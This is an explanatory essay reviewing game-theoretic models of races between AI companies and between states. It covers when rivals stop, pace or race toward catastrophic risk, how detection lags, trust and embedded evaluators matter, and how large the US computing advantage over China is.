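In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh work out for this contest, one company has the role of stopping first and the other responds. Both end up at the ceiling, where they are much worse off than if neither had started.

Neither company stops earlier because the first to stop does worse than if it had stayed in the race. If A stops at the joint optimum, B can take A's half of the market without A being able to respond, so B continues alone to a level of 2.34. By then B has 79% of the market, and the chance of disaster has reached 54%. A's expected value is 3.8 and B's is 14.1, whereas A would get 7.3 by staying in the race to the ceiling. These are the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, even though each company sees everything the other does.

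The company that goes first stops well below the ceiling only when the contest is very steep, with *θ* above about 1.8. Its rival then quickly takes nearly the whole market, has little left to win, and soon stops too. The first company gives up market share in return for a smaller risk.

The ceiling rises with the strength of the rivalry. If *θ* were 0.5, the ceiling would be 2.53 and the chance of disaster 58%. With *θ* back at 1 and five equal companies instead of two, each company has four-fifths of the market to take from the others, so the ceiling rises to 4.26 and the chance of disaster to 89%. The joint optimum stays at 1.01.

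Greater danger lowers the limit on how far two rivals go. If the initial hazard rate were 0.4 instead of 0.2, two companies acting together would never start. If they competed, they could go as far as 1.73, with a 63% chance of disaster. That is lower than the 78% in the original example, but still very high for a technology that neither company should want to develop.

### Profits and lives

Even at the joint optimum, the companies accept a 22% chance of disaster to raise their expected value by about 5%. This is because the calculation includes only profits, so the only loss when a company disappears is the profit it would have made.

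In Jones's terms, the companies act like a planner who values a year of life at just one year of consumption. They stop when growth divided by the hazard rate falls to 1, whereas a planner for average Americans would stop at about 6. In the contest, this ratio starts at only 1.5. So if the disaster would kill everyone, and if people's consumption grew as fast as the prize, a social planner would not let the race begin.

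The planner might be less strict if the public gained much more than the companies did, but consumption would have to grow at least six times as fast as the prize before the planner would go as far as the companies' joint optimum. An agreement that moved the companies from the ceiling to their joint optimum would cut the chance of disaster from 78% to 22%, but most of that 22% would still be too much risk for everyone else.

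### If the danger outlasts the race

The ceiling depends on the assumption that stopping removes the danger. A finished AI system might stay dangerous, for example because someone could steal it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore also consider a hazard rate that stays at its peak after both companies have stopped.

A company then faces the existing danger whether it stops or not, so it weighs only the danger it would add. With a hazard rate of *λ* and a discount rate of *r*, it continues as long as the growth rate of its profit is above

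(the rate at which *λ* is rising) / (*r* + *λ*).

In the contest, *λ* always rises by 40% per unit, so this fraction is 0.4*λ*/(0.1 + *λ*), which never reaches 0.4. A tied company's growth rate is 0.8, so there is no longer any ceiling. Two companies acting as one would still stop at 1.01, by a coincidence of the numbers, although a disaster would then be certain eventually.

Adding the same amount of danger at every level now makes the race longer instead of shorter. Companies that already expect a disaster soon have little future profit to protect, so they lose little by taking a bit more risk. How far the paper's more hopeful results apply to AI therefore depends on how much of the danger comes from building new systems rather than having them.

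The results could also change if each company added to the danger, instead of the leader alone setting it. If one company stopped, the race would then be safer for the other, and Fudenberg and Koh suspect that this might encourage the other to keep going longer.

### When news of a stop travels slowly

The model so far assumes that each company learns immediately when its rival stops. In practice, rivals might take months to confirm a lab's announcement that it had stopped training larger models. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a random delay before a company learns that its rival has stopped. The news is always true, but until it arrives the company can't tell whether its rival has stopped.

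They study the delay in a simpler example, where the companies have already reached the point at which each would stop if the other did. A company's own progress raises its profit at a rate *a* of 0.5, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate *b* of 0.25. The hazard rate *λ* is constant at 1, and the discount rate *r* is 0.1. With current profit set to 1, three outcomes matter:

- If both stop now, each gets 1/*r*, or 10.
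- If both race until disaster strikes, each gets 1/(*r* + *λ* − *a* + *b*), or 1.18.
- If one stops and the other never finds out, the one that stopped gets 1/(*r* + *λ* + *b*), or 0.74.

A company that stops first is gambling on the news getting through. While it waits, it loses customers and remains exposed to the danger its rival is creating. Let *ω* be the rate at which news arrives, so that the average delay is 1/*ω*. The value of stopping first is then

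0.74 + 9.26 · *ω*/(*ω* + 1.35),

which rises towards 10 as the delay shrinks. It equals the value of racing, 1.18, when

*ω* = *ra*/(*λ* − *a* + *b*) = 0.05/0.75 = 1/15.

If the average delay in news is longer than 15 units, a company whose rival is racing does better by racing too. Both companies racing forever then becomes an equilibrium, and it leads to certain disaster. This outcome isn't inevitable, because both companies stopping at once is still an equilibrium.

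Fifteen units is a very long delay in this example, because a race lasts only one unit on average before disaster. The rival would have only a 1 in 16 chance of hearing the news in time. That is enough because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. If the hazard rate were 0.6, the delay could be no longer than 7 units, and the rival would need about a 1 in 5 chance of finding out in time. Companies therefore need less transparency when the technology is more dangerous, provided that they know how dangerous it is.

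When news travels faster than the threshold, every equilibrium in this example ends with both companies stopping. But each would rather stop second, since the company that stops second gains ground before it hears that its rival has stopped. So both may continue past the ceiling, each hoping the other will stop first. With fast enough detection, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay, because outlasting a rival brings only a brief advantage, while every moment of holding out hurts both companies.

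### Doubt about the rival

A company might also suspect that its rival will never stop. The rival's leaders may think the danger is imaginary or want to win at any price. Fudenberg and Koh model this by supposing that each company is rational with some probability and otherwise "crazy", meaning that it races forever. In their model, trust is the probability that the rival is rational.

With an average delay of 2 units and the other numbers as before, trust falls into three zones.

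| Chance that the rival is rational | What rational companies do |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Race forever in every equilibrium |
| 9–17% | Either stop together at once or race forever |
| Above 17% | Can still stop together, and are unlikely to race forever |

In the middle zone, a company will stop on an agreed date if it expects a rational rival to do the same. But neither will stop first in the hope that the other follows, so if both are racing, they keep racing. In the top zone, stopping first is worth the risk that the rival doesn't follow. If each company thinks its rival is as likely to be rational as not, the probability that two rational companies race forever is at most about 4%.

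That figure applies only when both companies are rational. If each has a 50% chance of being crazy, there is a 75% chance that at least one is, and then disaster is certain no matter how sensibly the other behaves.

The thresholds are low because the example makes stopping together so valuable. With a hazard rate of 0.6 instead of 1, rational companies race forever in every equilibrium unless trust is at least 38%. So the zones are a better guide to how trust works than to how much trust real companies would need.

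### Why faster detection can hurt

In a one-shot race, information about rivals' capabilities could increase the danger by tempting a team to gamble. In this model, learning sooner that a rival has stopped can also do harm, because it can tempt a company to delay its own stop. The table shows what a rational company can expect if it thinks there is an 8.3% chance that its rival is rational. The figures are new calculations from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas.

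| Average delay | Stop on the agreed date | Keep racing until news arrives that the rival has stopped | Stop first | Race against a rival that is also racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.25 | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

Suppose the companies have agreed to stop today. Each can stop as agreed or keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. If that proof arrives with a delay of 4, waiting for it means racing through a long and dangerous period, so a rational company stops as agreed. With a delay of 1, the wait is short enough to be the better choice, so both companies keep racing and neither ever gets the proof it is waiting for.

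One company could instead stop first. With a delay of 1, stopping first is worth 1.07, less than the 1.18 from racing. No form of stopping is stable at that delay, so every equilibrium ends in disaster. With a delay of 0.25, a rational rival would respond quickly enough to make stopping first worth 1.31, and racing forever is no longer an equilibrium.

At this level of trust, an average detection delay below about 2.3 units rules out stopping together, but stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.56. Between those two points, the companies would be better off with slower detection. The gap narrows as trust rises and disappears once trust exceeds about 12%. If a company thinks the chance that its rival is rational is below about 5%, even instant detection wouldn't make stopping first worthwhile.

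In *Racing to Ruin*, a company that stops first can never start again, which makes stopping first as big a gamble as it could be. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a less drastic pause, in which one AI lab stops training new models and resumes if the others don't follow. He also warns that companies rarely act on the kind of ambiguous evidence that conditional pauses rely on, whereas the news in *Racing to Ruin* is never wrong. A later model by Fudenberg and Koh lets companies slow down, speed up again, and hide what they have built.

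## When competing firms slow down without a government

Slowing down is less risky for a company that can speed up again if its rival doesn't slow down too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh drop the rule from their earlier model that a company can never restart. Two companies choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and each sees the other's progress immediately.

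Safety now improves too, through a threshold that rises at a fixed speed *s* between 0 and 1, whatever the companies do. The threshold stands for things like the state of alignment research or how well institutions have prepared. The hazard rate is zero while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier is ahead, the hazard rate is positive and may rise with the distance between them. The companies can therefore develop AI at speed *s* forever with no risk. If they get ahead of the threshold and then pause, the danger lasts until the threshold catches up.

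Until a disaster ruins both companies, a company at level *x* with a rival at level *y* earns

exp(*αx* − *βy*).

A company's profit rises with its own progress at a rate *α* and falls with its rival's progress at a smaller rate *β*, so both companies earn more when they advance together. The examples below again use illustrative numbers, taken from one of the paper's cases, in which *α* is 2, *β* is 1, *s* is 0.5 and the discount rate *r* is 3.

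### Racing, pacing and the effective hazard

A company that follows the racing strategy develops at full speed no matter what happens. Pacing is more complicated, because it depends on who is ahead:

- A company that is behind races until it catches up. This adds no danger, since only the frontier matters.
- A company that is ahead chooses when to slow down and let its rival catch up. If its lead is too valuable, it may never do so.
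- Two level companies race up to the threshold and then advance with it at speed *s*. If they are slightly ahead of the threshold, they pause until it reaches them. If they are far ahead, they race on, because waiting would cost too much.

In a race, the hazard may rise as the companies get further ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh summarize this with the effective hazard, *λ*, which is the constant hazard rate that would make an endless race worth the same to the companies as it is under the actual hazard. They calculate *λ* for a race that starts with both companies level with the threshold.

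With current profit set to 1, two companies that pace together forever each expect

1 / (*r* − *s*(*α* − *β*)) = 1/2.5 = 0.400.

If they race, their profits grow twice as fast but they face the hazard, so each expects

1 / (*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*) = 1 / (2 + *λ*).

When the effective hazard is 0.9, that comes to 0.345.

### The two cutoffs

Suppose two level companies are about to race, but first spend one more moment pacing. Per unit of time, each ends up 1 − *s* less advanced than it would have been. Its own lost progress costs it *α*(1 − *s*) of its profit, and its rival's lost progress gives back *β*(1 − *s*). In return, it avoids a hazard of *λ*. Waiting together is worthwhile if

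*λ* > (1 − *s*)(*α* − *β*), which is 0.5 here.

Now suppose that only the leader slows down, while a rival behind it keeps racing. The leader loses the same *α*(1 − *s*) and gets nothing back. Slowing down alone is worthwhile only if

*λ* > (1 − *s*)*α*, which is 1.0 here.

Below the lower cutoff, it is an equilibrium for both companies to race, but not for both to pace permanently. A company that races alone does at least as well as it would in a mutual race, and at this level of danger even a mutual race is worth more than pacing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that an endless race is the only possible outcome if the companies also discount the future heavily enough. In the example, that would require *r* + *λ* to be above 5, but it is at most 3.5, so the companies might find some pattern other than an endless race, though not permanent pacing.

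Between the cutoffs, pacing and always racing are both equilibria. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is still an equilibrium, but always racing is not, because a company in the lead would slow down even if its rival never did.

This also protects a company that stops. Its rival is then alone at the frontier and has its own reasons to avoid a disaster, which would ruin both. Fudenberg and Koh use this argument to put an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any given date, in any equilibrium. The limit applies when *r* > *α* and *s* > 1/2.

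### Why reacting matters

Between the cutoffs, pacing is stable only because the companies can respond to each other. The table shows each company's expected profit if the two were level and had to make one permanent choice between pacing and racing. The figures are new calculations using Fudenberg and Koh's profit formula, and they assume that the hazard is the same however far capabilities are ahead of safety.

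| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | Race while the rival paces | Pace while the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.556 | 0.303 |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.256 |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.370 | 0.238 |

At a hazard of 0.9, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both companies race and get 0.345 each instead of the 0.400 they would get if both slowed down. But if each company can see the other start racing and immediately race too, neither can get the 0.417 from racing alone. Starting to race would then bring only 0.345, so neither does.

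At 1.2, the companies face a trust dilemma if they choose only once. If they can react to each other, the bad equilibrium disappears, because whichever company is ahead will slow down. At 0.3, both companies prefer a mutual race to pacing, so watching each other can't produce lasting restraint.

An online essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, complains that most people who discuss AI assume the race is one. In this model, whether it is one depends on how dangerous AI is and whether the companies can react.

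### Slowing down first

In a race already under way at an effective hazard of 0.9, either company could try slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leader is level with the safety threshold and 0.10 ahead of its rival. If the leader paces while the rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time.

Slowing down is worth 0.370 per unit of the leader's initial profit if the rival also starts to pace, compared with 0.345 for racing from the beginning. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has to start racing again without its lead and gets 0.340. A leader that is sure its rival will always race therefore races too, although both would be better off pacing.

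The leader loses little if the attempt fails, because it faces no danger while it waits. On these figures, it should slow down if it thinks the rival is more than 17% likely to start pacing once the two are level. With a lead of 0.20 instead of 0.10, that threshold rises to 48%. If the hazard is constant and the lead is above about 0.29, the leader would race forever even if it were certain the rival would cooperate.

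In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a long lead made the leader safer because it could be careful and still win. In this model, nobody ever wins outright. A leader that slows down gives up its lead, and it loses more by doing so when the lead is longer.

If a company that is level with its rival slows down alone, the rival sets the frontier and the danger stays the same. The company gains nothing unless the rival responds.

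### From racing to pacing

When *λ* is between the cutoffs, the companies can move from racing to pacing without any change in the technology or the profits, but each has to expect the other to pace. An agreed date and a way to check that both have slowed down might be enough, without a fine. But the model doesn't show how companies that expect a race would come to trust each other.

Faster safety progress could remove the racing equilibrium, because a company gives up less by keeping pace with a threshold that moves faster. With a constant hazard of 0.9, for example, raising *s* from 0.5 to just above 0.55 brings the upper cutoff below 0.9.

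Safety progress helps less if the hazard rises in proportion to the frontier's distance ahead of safety, because safety progress slows the growth of that distance and so makes racing less dangerous too. With the same profit numbers, if the hazard rises by less than 4 for each unit of distance, racing remains an equilibrium however close *s* gets to 1. Patience also favours pacing when the hazard rises with distance, because patient companies care more about the greater dangers later in the race.

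The companies may also wait too long to agree on a pause, because an agreement that would have suited both early in the race may suit neither later. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two companies that are level with each other and more than about 0.06 ahead of safety would rather race on than pause together, even if they trusted each other completely. Racing companies get that far ahead in about 0.12 units of time. If the danger builds up gradually, as in the paper's illustration, the limit is roughly ten times as large.

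### When pacing can last

Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies with different and more general profit functions. They find that two companies can sustain pacing exactly when each prefers it to a mutual race at every level of technology they will reach together.

To sustain a mutual slowdown, each company keeps to the slower pace as long as both always have, and races forever once either breaks away. Breaking away therefore leads to a mutual race. That threat can deter a company that values the race less than the slowdown, but not one that prefers the race.

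The result depends on three main conditions. A company's own progress must raise its profit at a rate of at least *α*, its rival's progress must never raise it, and the hazard must never exceed (1 − *s*)*α*. The limit on the hazard makes the threat believable, because in a more dangerous race a company might rather slow down than carry out its threat. A constant hazard of 0.9 meets this limit.

Pacing works only if both companies prefer it, so the company with more to gain from a race determines how high the hazard must be. Suppose that progress by company A lowers B's profit at a rate of only 0.5, while B's progress still lowers A's at a rate of 1. B then prefers a mutual race whenever the hazard is below 0.75, so pacing fails at a hazard of 0.6 even though A wants it.

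The companies can sometimes do better than pacing. If the hazard is constant and between the cutoffs, and *r* + *λ* is less than *α*, Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which the companies take turns, one racing while the other waits. Both expect more profit from this than from pacing, even though it puts everyone in danger, so better cooperation between companies can increase the risk to the public.

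### Hidden progress

AI companies often have unreleased models, and a rival may not know how good those models are. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a model and releasing it. In this setup, a company sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases a model, and only released models bring in profits or create danger.

A company can now break away and race in secret until its first faster models come out. By then it has a lead that its rival can never close, because neither can go faster than full speed. At a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.400. Breaking away is worth 0.382 if the lag before release is 0.3, but 0.410 if the lag is 1, so pacing collapses at the longer lag.

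| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

These are new calculations from Fudenberg and Koh's formula. For comparison, a race at a hazard of 0.9 lasts about 1.1 units of time on average before disaster. At a hazard of 1 or more, racing isn't worthwhile even against a rival that never responds, so the lag doesn't matter.

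In this model, a shorter detection lag never makes pacing harder to sustain, whereas faster detection sometimes did harm in Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model. A shorter lag still doesn't guarantee pacing, because two companies that both expect a race can end up in one.

### Evaluators inside companies

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators work inside them and report on unreleased models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls this the key step for verifying any commitment to pace. In the example with a hazard of 0.9, cutting the lag from 1 to 0.5 would make pacing possible. Each company would then have a reason to accept evaluators if the other did too.

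For this to work, a company's rival has to learn how fast the company is moving well before release. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before the public did, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Testing at that stage barely shortens the delay before the rival finds out. Apollo Research is becoming an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the question. But deeper access is possible. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how METR, an independent evaluator, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

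METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help other developers. This secrecy need not prevent pacing, because a rival in the model needs to know how fast a company is moving but not its methods.

The quality of the estimate is a bigger problem. METR spent 11 weeks on the review and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a company that breaks away exactly doubles its speed, so a rival with such a wide range of estimates could not tell a small lapse from an all-out race. Kinniment, Shetty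 and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Companies in the model observe each other's released technology perfectly, and a single departure from the slowdown starts a permanent race. Real measurements are imperfect, so a false alarm could start one too. A more forgiving rule would avoid some of these mistakes, but it would also let more real departures go unpunished.

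Apollo Research adds that some of the worst risks may come from AI models that companies use internally, long before release. The version of the economic model with a lag leaves this out. If hidden AI models were dangerous, a company racing in secret would face the danger before it earned the profits. This would make secret racing less tempting, but the company's rival and the public would face a danger they couldn't see.

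### Where profits and lives diverge

When the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, profit-seeking companies prefer racing to pacing, so neither trust nor transparency can make pacing last. At a constant hazard of 0.3, a mutual race is worth 0.435 to each company, about 9% more than pacing. Disaster is then certain eventually, and it comes after 3.3 units of time on average.

A planner who counted lives would set a much lower cutoff. If a disaster would kill everyone and consumption grew as fast as profits, a planner who valued a year of life at six years of consumption would pace at any hazard above 0.5/6, or about 0.08. That cutoff would fall further as people got richer.

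For hazards between about 0.08 and 0.5, the companies would therefore race while the planner would pace. Even if evaluators confirmed that both companies were racing, neither would want to stop. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if the companies took into account some of the harm a disaster does to everyone else.

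## Races between states

A government, unlike an AI company, can order every developer on its territory to slow down. Companies in the same country then no longer need to trust each other, so the government could in principle act as a planner for its own country. If it had no foreign competitor, its choice could even match a world planner's.

A foreign competitor changes the calculation because part of the reward for winning comes at other people's expense. If AI makes the United States more powerful than China, a planner for the world counts both the US gain and China's loss, while the US government counts only the gain.

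Real governments are also less unified than a planner. Roussel and colleagues treat each state as one rational player, but they acknowledge that policy results from many smaller contests within it. In the United States, the party in power wants to win the next election, which can favour decisions that hurt the country in the long run.

### How much of the danger one state controls

In Jones's first model, the planner stops AI once the hazard rate *δ*, multiplied by the value of a year of life *v*, exceeds the growth rate *g*. A single state that stops gives up its own growth but removes only part of the danger. If *φ* is the share of the worldwide hazard that would disappear, stopping alone is worthwhile only if

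*φδv* > *g*, or *δ* > *g* / (*φv*).

The table uses Jones's growth rate of 10% and his value of 6 for a year of life in the United States.

| Share of the danger the state can remove | Hazard rate above which it should stop alone |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.7% a year |
| 50% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 16.7% |

Suppose two equal states each cause half of the danger. Both would be better off stopping together at any hazard rate above 1.7%, but at rates between 1.7% and 3.3%, neither would stop alone.

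The share of the danger that a state removes by stopping depends on how its rival responds. If the state causes half of the danger and there is an even chance that the rival would stop too, stopping removes three-quarters of the danger on average, and the state's threshold falls to 2.2%. If the rival would instead speed up and replace half of the danger the state had removed, the threshold rises to 6.7%.

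The formula also assumes that a state that stops loses all of the growth from AI and suffers no other harm. Neither is likely, because the state would get some of the benefits of its rival's AI through trade and copying, and the rival might use its lead to threaten it. So *g* should be the growth that the state loses plus the harm from falling behind. For a state that causes half of the danger and would lose half of the growth (5%), the threshold is 1.7%, the same as the planner's, if falling behind does no further harm. It rises to 8.3% if each year of falling behind does as much harm as a lasting 20% cut in consumption.

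### Close races and desperate laggards

A state that waits can sometimes still win. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that gradually learn how a dangerous technology works. At each step, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, once it has learned enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Greater power improves a state's chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both states. A state that masters the technology completely can win without any danger. Winning is worth 0, a disaster is worth −1, and losing is worth −*e*, where the enmity *e* is between 0 and 1, so a disaster is always worse than losing.

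Suppose the states are level, both partway to mastery and both waiting. Each has an even chance of getting there first, so its average payoff is −*e*/2. In one of the paper's examples, deploying the weaker version has a 50% chance of ending the race at once, including a 5% chance of disaster. Ending the race early would add 0.5 · *e*/2 to a state's average payoff, and the risk of disaster would subtract 0.05. So both states are willing to wait as long as enmity is no higher than 0.2.

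A state that has fallen behind has less to gain from waiting. It also runs a greater risk with the same technology because it understands the technology less well. In another example, the weaker version has an 11% chance of causing a disaster if the laggard uses it, and a 1% chance once the laggard has caught up. If enmity is high and the weaker version has a reasonable chance of winning, the laggard gambles, and the world would be safer if it caught up. If enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard doesn't gamble, and the race gets more dangerous as it catches up.

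Emery-Xu and colleagues are more worried about close races, at least when the states can see each other's capabilities. But in their model each state chooses only once, so a state that holds back cannot catch up later. In Stafford and colleagues' model, two evenly matched states can wait and learn, and still have even odds of winning.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb to illustrate the extra danger of a decisive race, meaning one that leaves little to luck. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing their work on nuclear fission. By 1942, the US and British governments were confident that more effort would produce a bomb. American spending on it reached 0.4% of GDP in 1944, and the first test went ahead even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared it might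 ignite the atmosphere. The example fits the theory, but by 1942 the United States was also at war with Germany, which could explain the change just as well.

In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early draft of the same work, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) suggest that an AI race would be decisive if progress comes mainly from adding computing power to known methods. If researchers still have to find the right algorithm, luck matters more.

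Safety research can backfire in Stafford and colleagues' model. With enmity at 0.3, the states can avoid using their most powerful versions if these carry more than about a 20% risk of disaster. Below about 17%, they always use them. A breakthrough that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, though further improvements would eventually make the race safer again. The analysis covers only the safest equilibrium in each case, so real states might do worse. Lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous, and Stafford and colleagues suggest that reducing it may do more good than widening or closing the gap between two powers.

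### Deploying at a loss

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025, David Tan asks how valuable AGI has to be before one of two rival states deploys it. AGI is safe with probability *π*. The state that deploys first pays *I* to do so and, if AGI is safe, takes the whole prize *V*. If AGI is unsafe, each state loses *D*, whichever deployed it.

The leader therefore expects *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*, and the follower expects −(1 − *π*)*D*. The shared loss cancels out, so leading is better as soon as

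*V* > *I* / *π*.

A planner for both states would count the loss twice and deploy only if

*V* > (*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*.

The value at which deployment covers the leader's own expected losses lies between these two thresholds. The table gives all three values when *I* is 10 and AGI has an 80% chance of being safe.

| Loss to each state from a catastrophe | Rivals deploy above | Leader breaks even at | Planner deploys above |
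|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |

Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds the suicide region, because a state in that range deploys AGI even though it expects to lose from doing so. A more severe catastrophe widens the region and does not deter states from deploying.

He contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so the loss from a nuclear war doesn't cancel out. With the same numbers, a state would strike only if victory were worth more than 37.5, and that threshold would rise to 262.5 if the loss from war were ten times as large.

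The result depends on what each state expects of the other. Suppose AGI is worth 25 and a catastrophe would be a loss of 100 for each state. The expected loss is 10 from deploying first and 20 from following, so it is better to go first. But if the rival were certain to hold off, a state could also wait and lose nothing. The two states would then be in a trust dilemma. Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given, on the grounds that the race has already begun. He notes that in a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which starts before the race does, cooperation can be stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the first mover's gain.

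A state is more willing to deploy AGI if it believes its rival is more careless. If it thinks its own AGI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 75%, its threshold in the example falls from 12.5 to 6.25. If it puts its rival's at 70%, the threshold falls to zero, so it would deploy AGI of any value to keep its rival from doing so. The more a state fears a catastrophe, the stronger this motive is. Both rivals can hold such beliefs, although at least one must be wrong.

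Tan expects monitoring to help only for a while. A state that sees its rival is years away from AGI has no need to hurry, but if it sees that the rival is about to succeed, it may deploy its own unsafe system in desperation.

### When self-interest favours a pause

Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* In their model, each of two states either pauses, which makes its AI safe, or races, which gives its AI a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if that state wins. A safe victory is worth 1, and a catastrophe brings a loss of *C*. In the examples below, losing to a rival whose AI is safe is worth 0.

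When two equal states both race, each has a 50% chance of winning. If luck plays little part in who wins, a state that pauses alone cuts its chance to 18% and reduces the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to 12.3%. Pausing alone is therefore worthwhile only if a catastrophe is nearly nine times as bad as a safe victory is good. If both states pause, the risk disappears and neither state's chance of winning changes, so a catastrophe has to be only about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good.

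The table gives new calculations based on Roussel and colleagues' formulas. It expresses the gap between the states as the leader's chance of winning if both pause or both race.

| Leader's chance of winning | Both race | Either both race or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6–8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8–4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
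| 88% | below 1.4 | never | 1.4–3.6 | above 3.6 |

On a scale where winning is worth 100 and a catastrophe is worth 0, these numbers mean that two equal states are certain to race if losing to the other is worth less than about 61, and certain to pause if it is worth more than about 90. Between those values, they need to trust each other in order to pause.

A state with a strong lead can pause alone and still probably win. The state that is behind then has a reason to race, as in Stafford and colleagues' model. Pausing is easier when luck plays a larger role in who wins. If the role of luck doubles, the two thresholds for equal states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2.

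Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see a loss of control as harmful. They point to opinion polls, the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the safety institutes that governments have founded since. This evidence shows that concern has grown. But *C* measures how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the prize for winning, and governments may now think that the prize is larger too.

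In the model, a mutual pause also doesn't reduce either state's growth, and one of them still wins afterwards, with AI that is certain to be safe. A planner for both states would therefore always choose the pause. If a pause meant giving up superintelligence for decades, or if safety research failed, the states would need a stronger reason to agree to it.

### Why the models disagree

Tan and Roussel both assume that a catastrophe would hurt both states and that the harm could exceed the value of winning. Tan's states never hold back, however bad the catastrophe would be, while Roussel's pause if it would be bad enough. The models differ in how much a state can reduce the danger by holding back alone. In Tan's basic model, the rival still deploys AGI that is just as dangerous, so *φ* in the formula above is zero. In Roussel's, a state that is equal to its rival removes 18% of the danger by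 pausing alone. A state that thinks its rival is more reckless believes that stopping would increase the danger, which makes *φ* negative.

How bad losing is compared with a disaster also matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow losing to be as bad as a disaster, in which case a state has no reason to let a rival win safely. Stafford and colleagues assume that a disaster is always worse, so states in their model sometimes wait.

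If a catastrophe would hurt only the state that caused it, the rival states Tan describes would deploy only when they expected to gain, as in his nuclear example. That would not end the race. Stafford and colleagues find that states still take dangerous risks when each suffers the harm from its own accidents, because a state is still hurt when its rival wins.

### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

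The United States leads China in AI, but the size of its lead depends on the measure. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), Dan Wang puts American AI companies six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones and says the United States has about seven times as much computing power. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that the United States has 77% of computing capacity and China has 12%, a ratio of about six to one.

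*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) uses a ratio of nine to one and argues that this is America's real advantage, rather than the few months by which its models are ahead. Pacing means running AI research below full speed while continuing to deploy AI. Parrack thinks it may cause little delay, since accidents have already forced OpenAI to halt training and cancel a release. Pacing would also give American companies time to protect their models from theft, which matters because a lead is worth little if a spy can copy it overnight.

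His main argument is that a state with more computing power can regain a lead it has given up. He estimates that a leading US company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If research speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power, as these figures suggest, the US company could match its rival's speed with 29% of its computing power. With 57%, it would be about 1.4 times as fast and could spend the rest on safety and security. At that speed, it could regain a six-month lead in about 15 months if its rival couldn't copy its work.

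Parrack adds that even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many of them, in the economy and in the military. This advantage would be reassuring if power grows with the number of AI systems a country can run. It would not help much in the winner-takes-all race Tan describes, where the first country to reach AGI gains control before the other can use its computers.

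Parrack considers the possibility that China pools its computing power while American companies compete with each other. A US company with a quarter of the American total would have a computing advantage of 2.25 to 1 over a single Chinese project, instead of 3.5 to 1, and its research would be about 1.5 times as fast.

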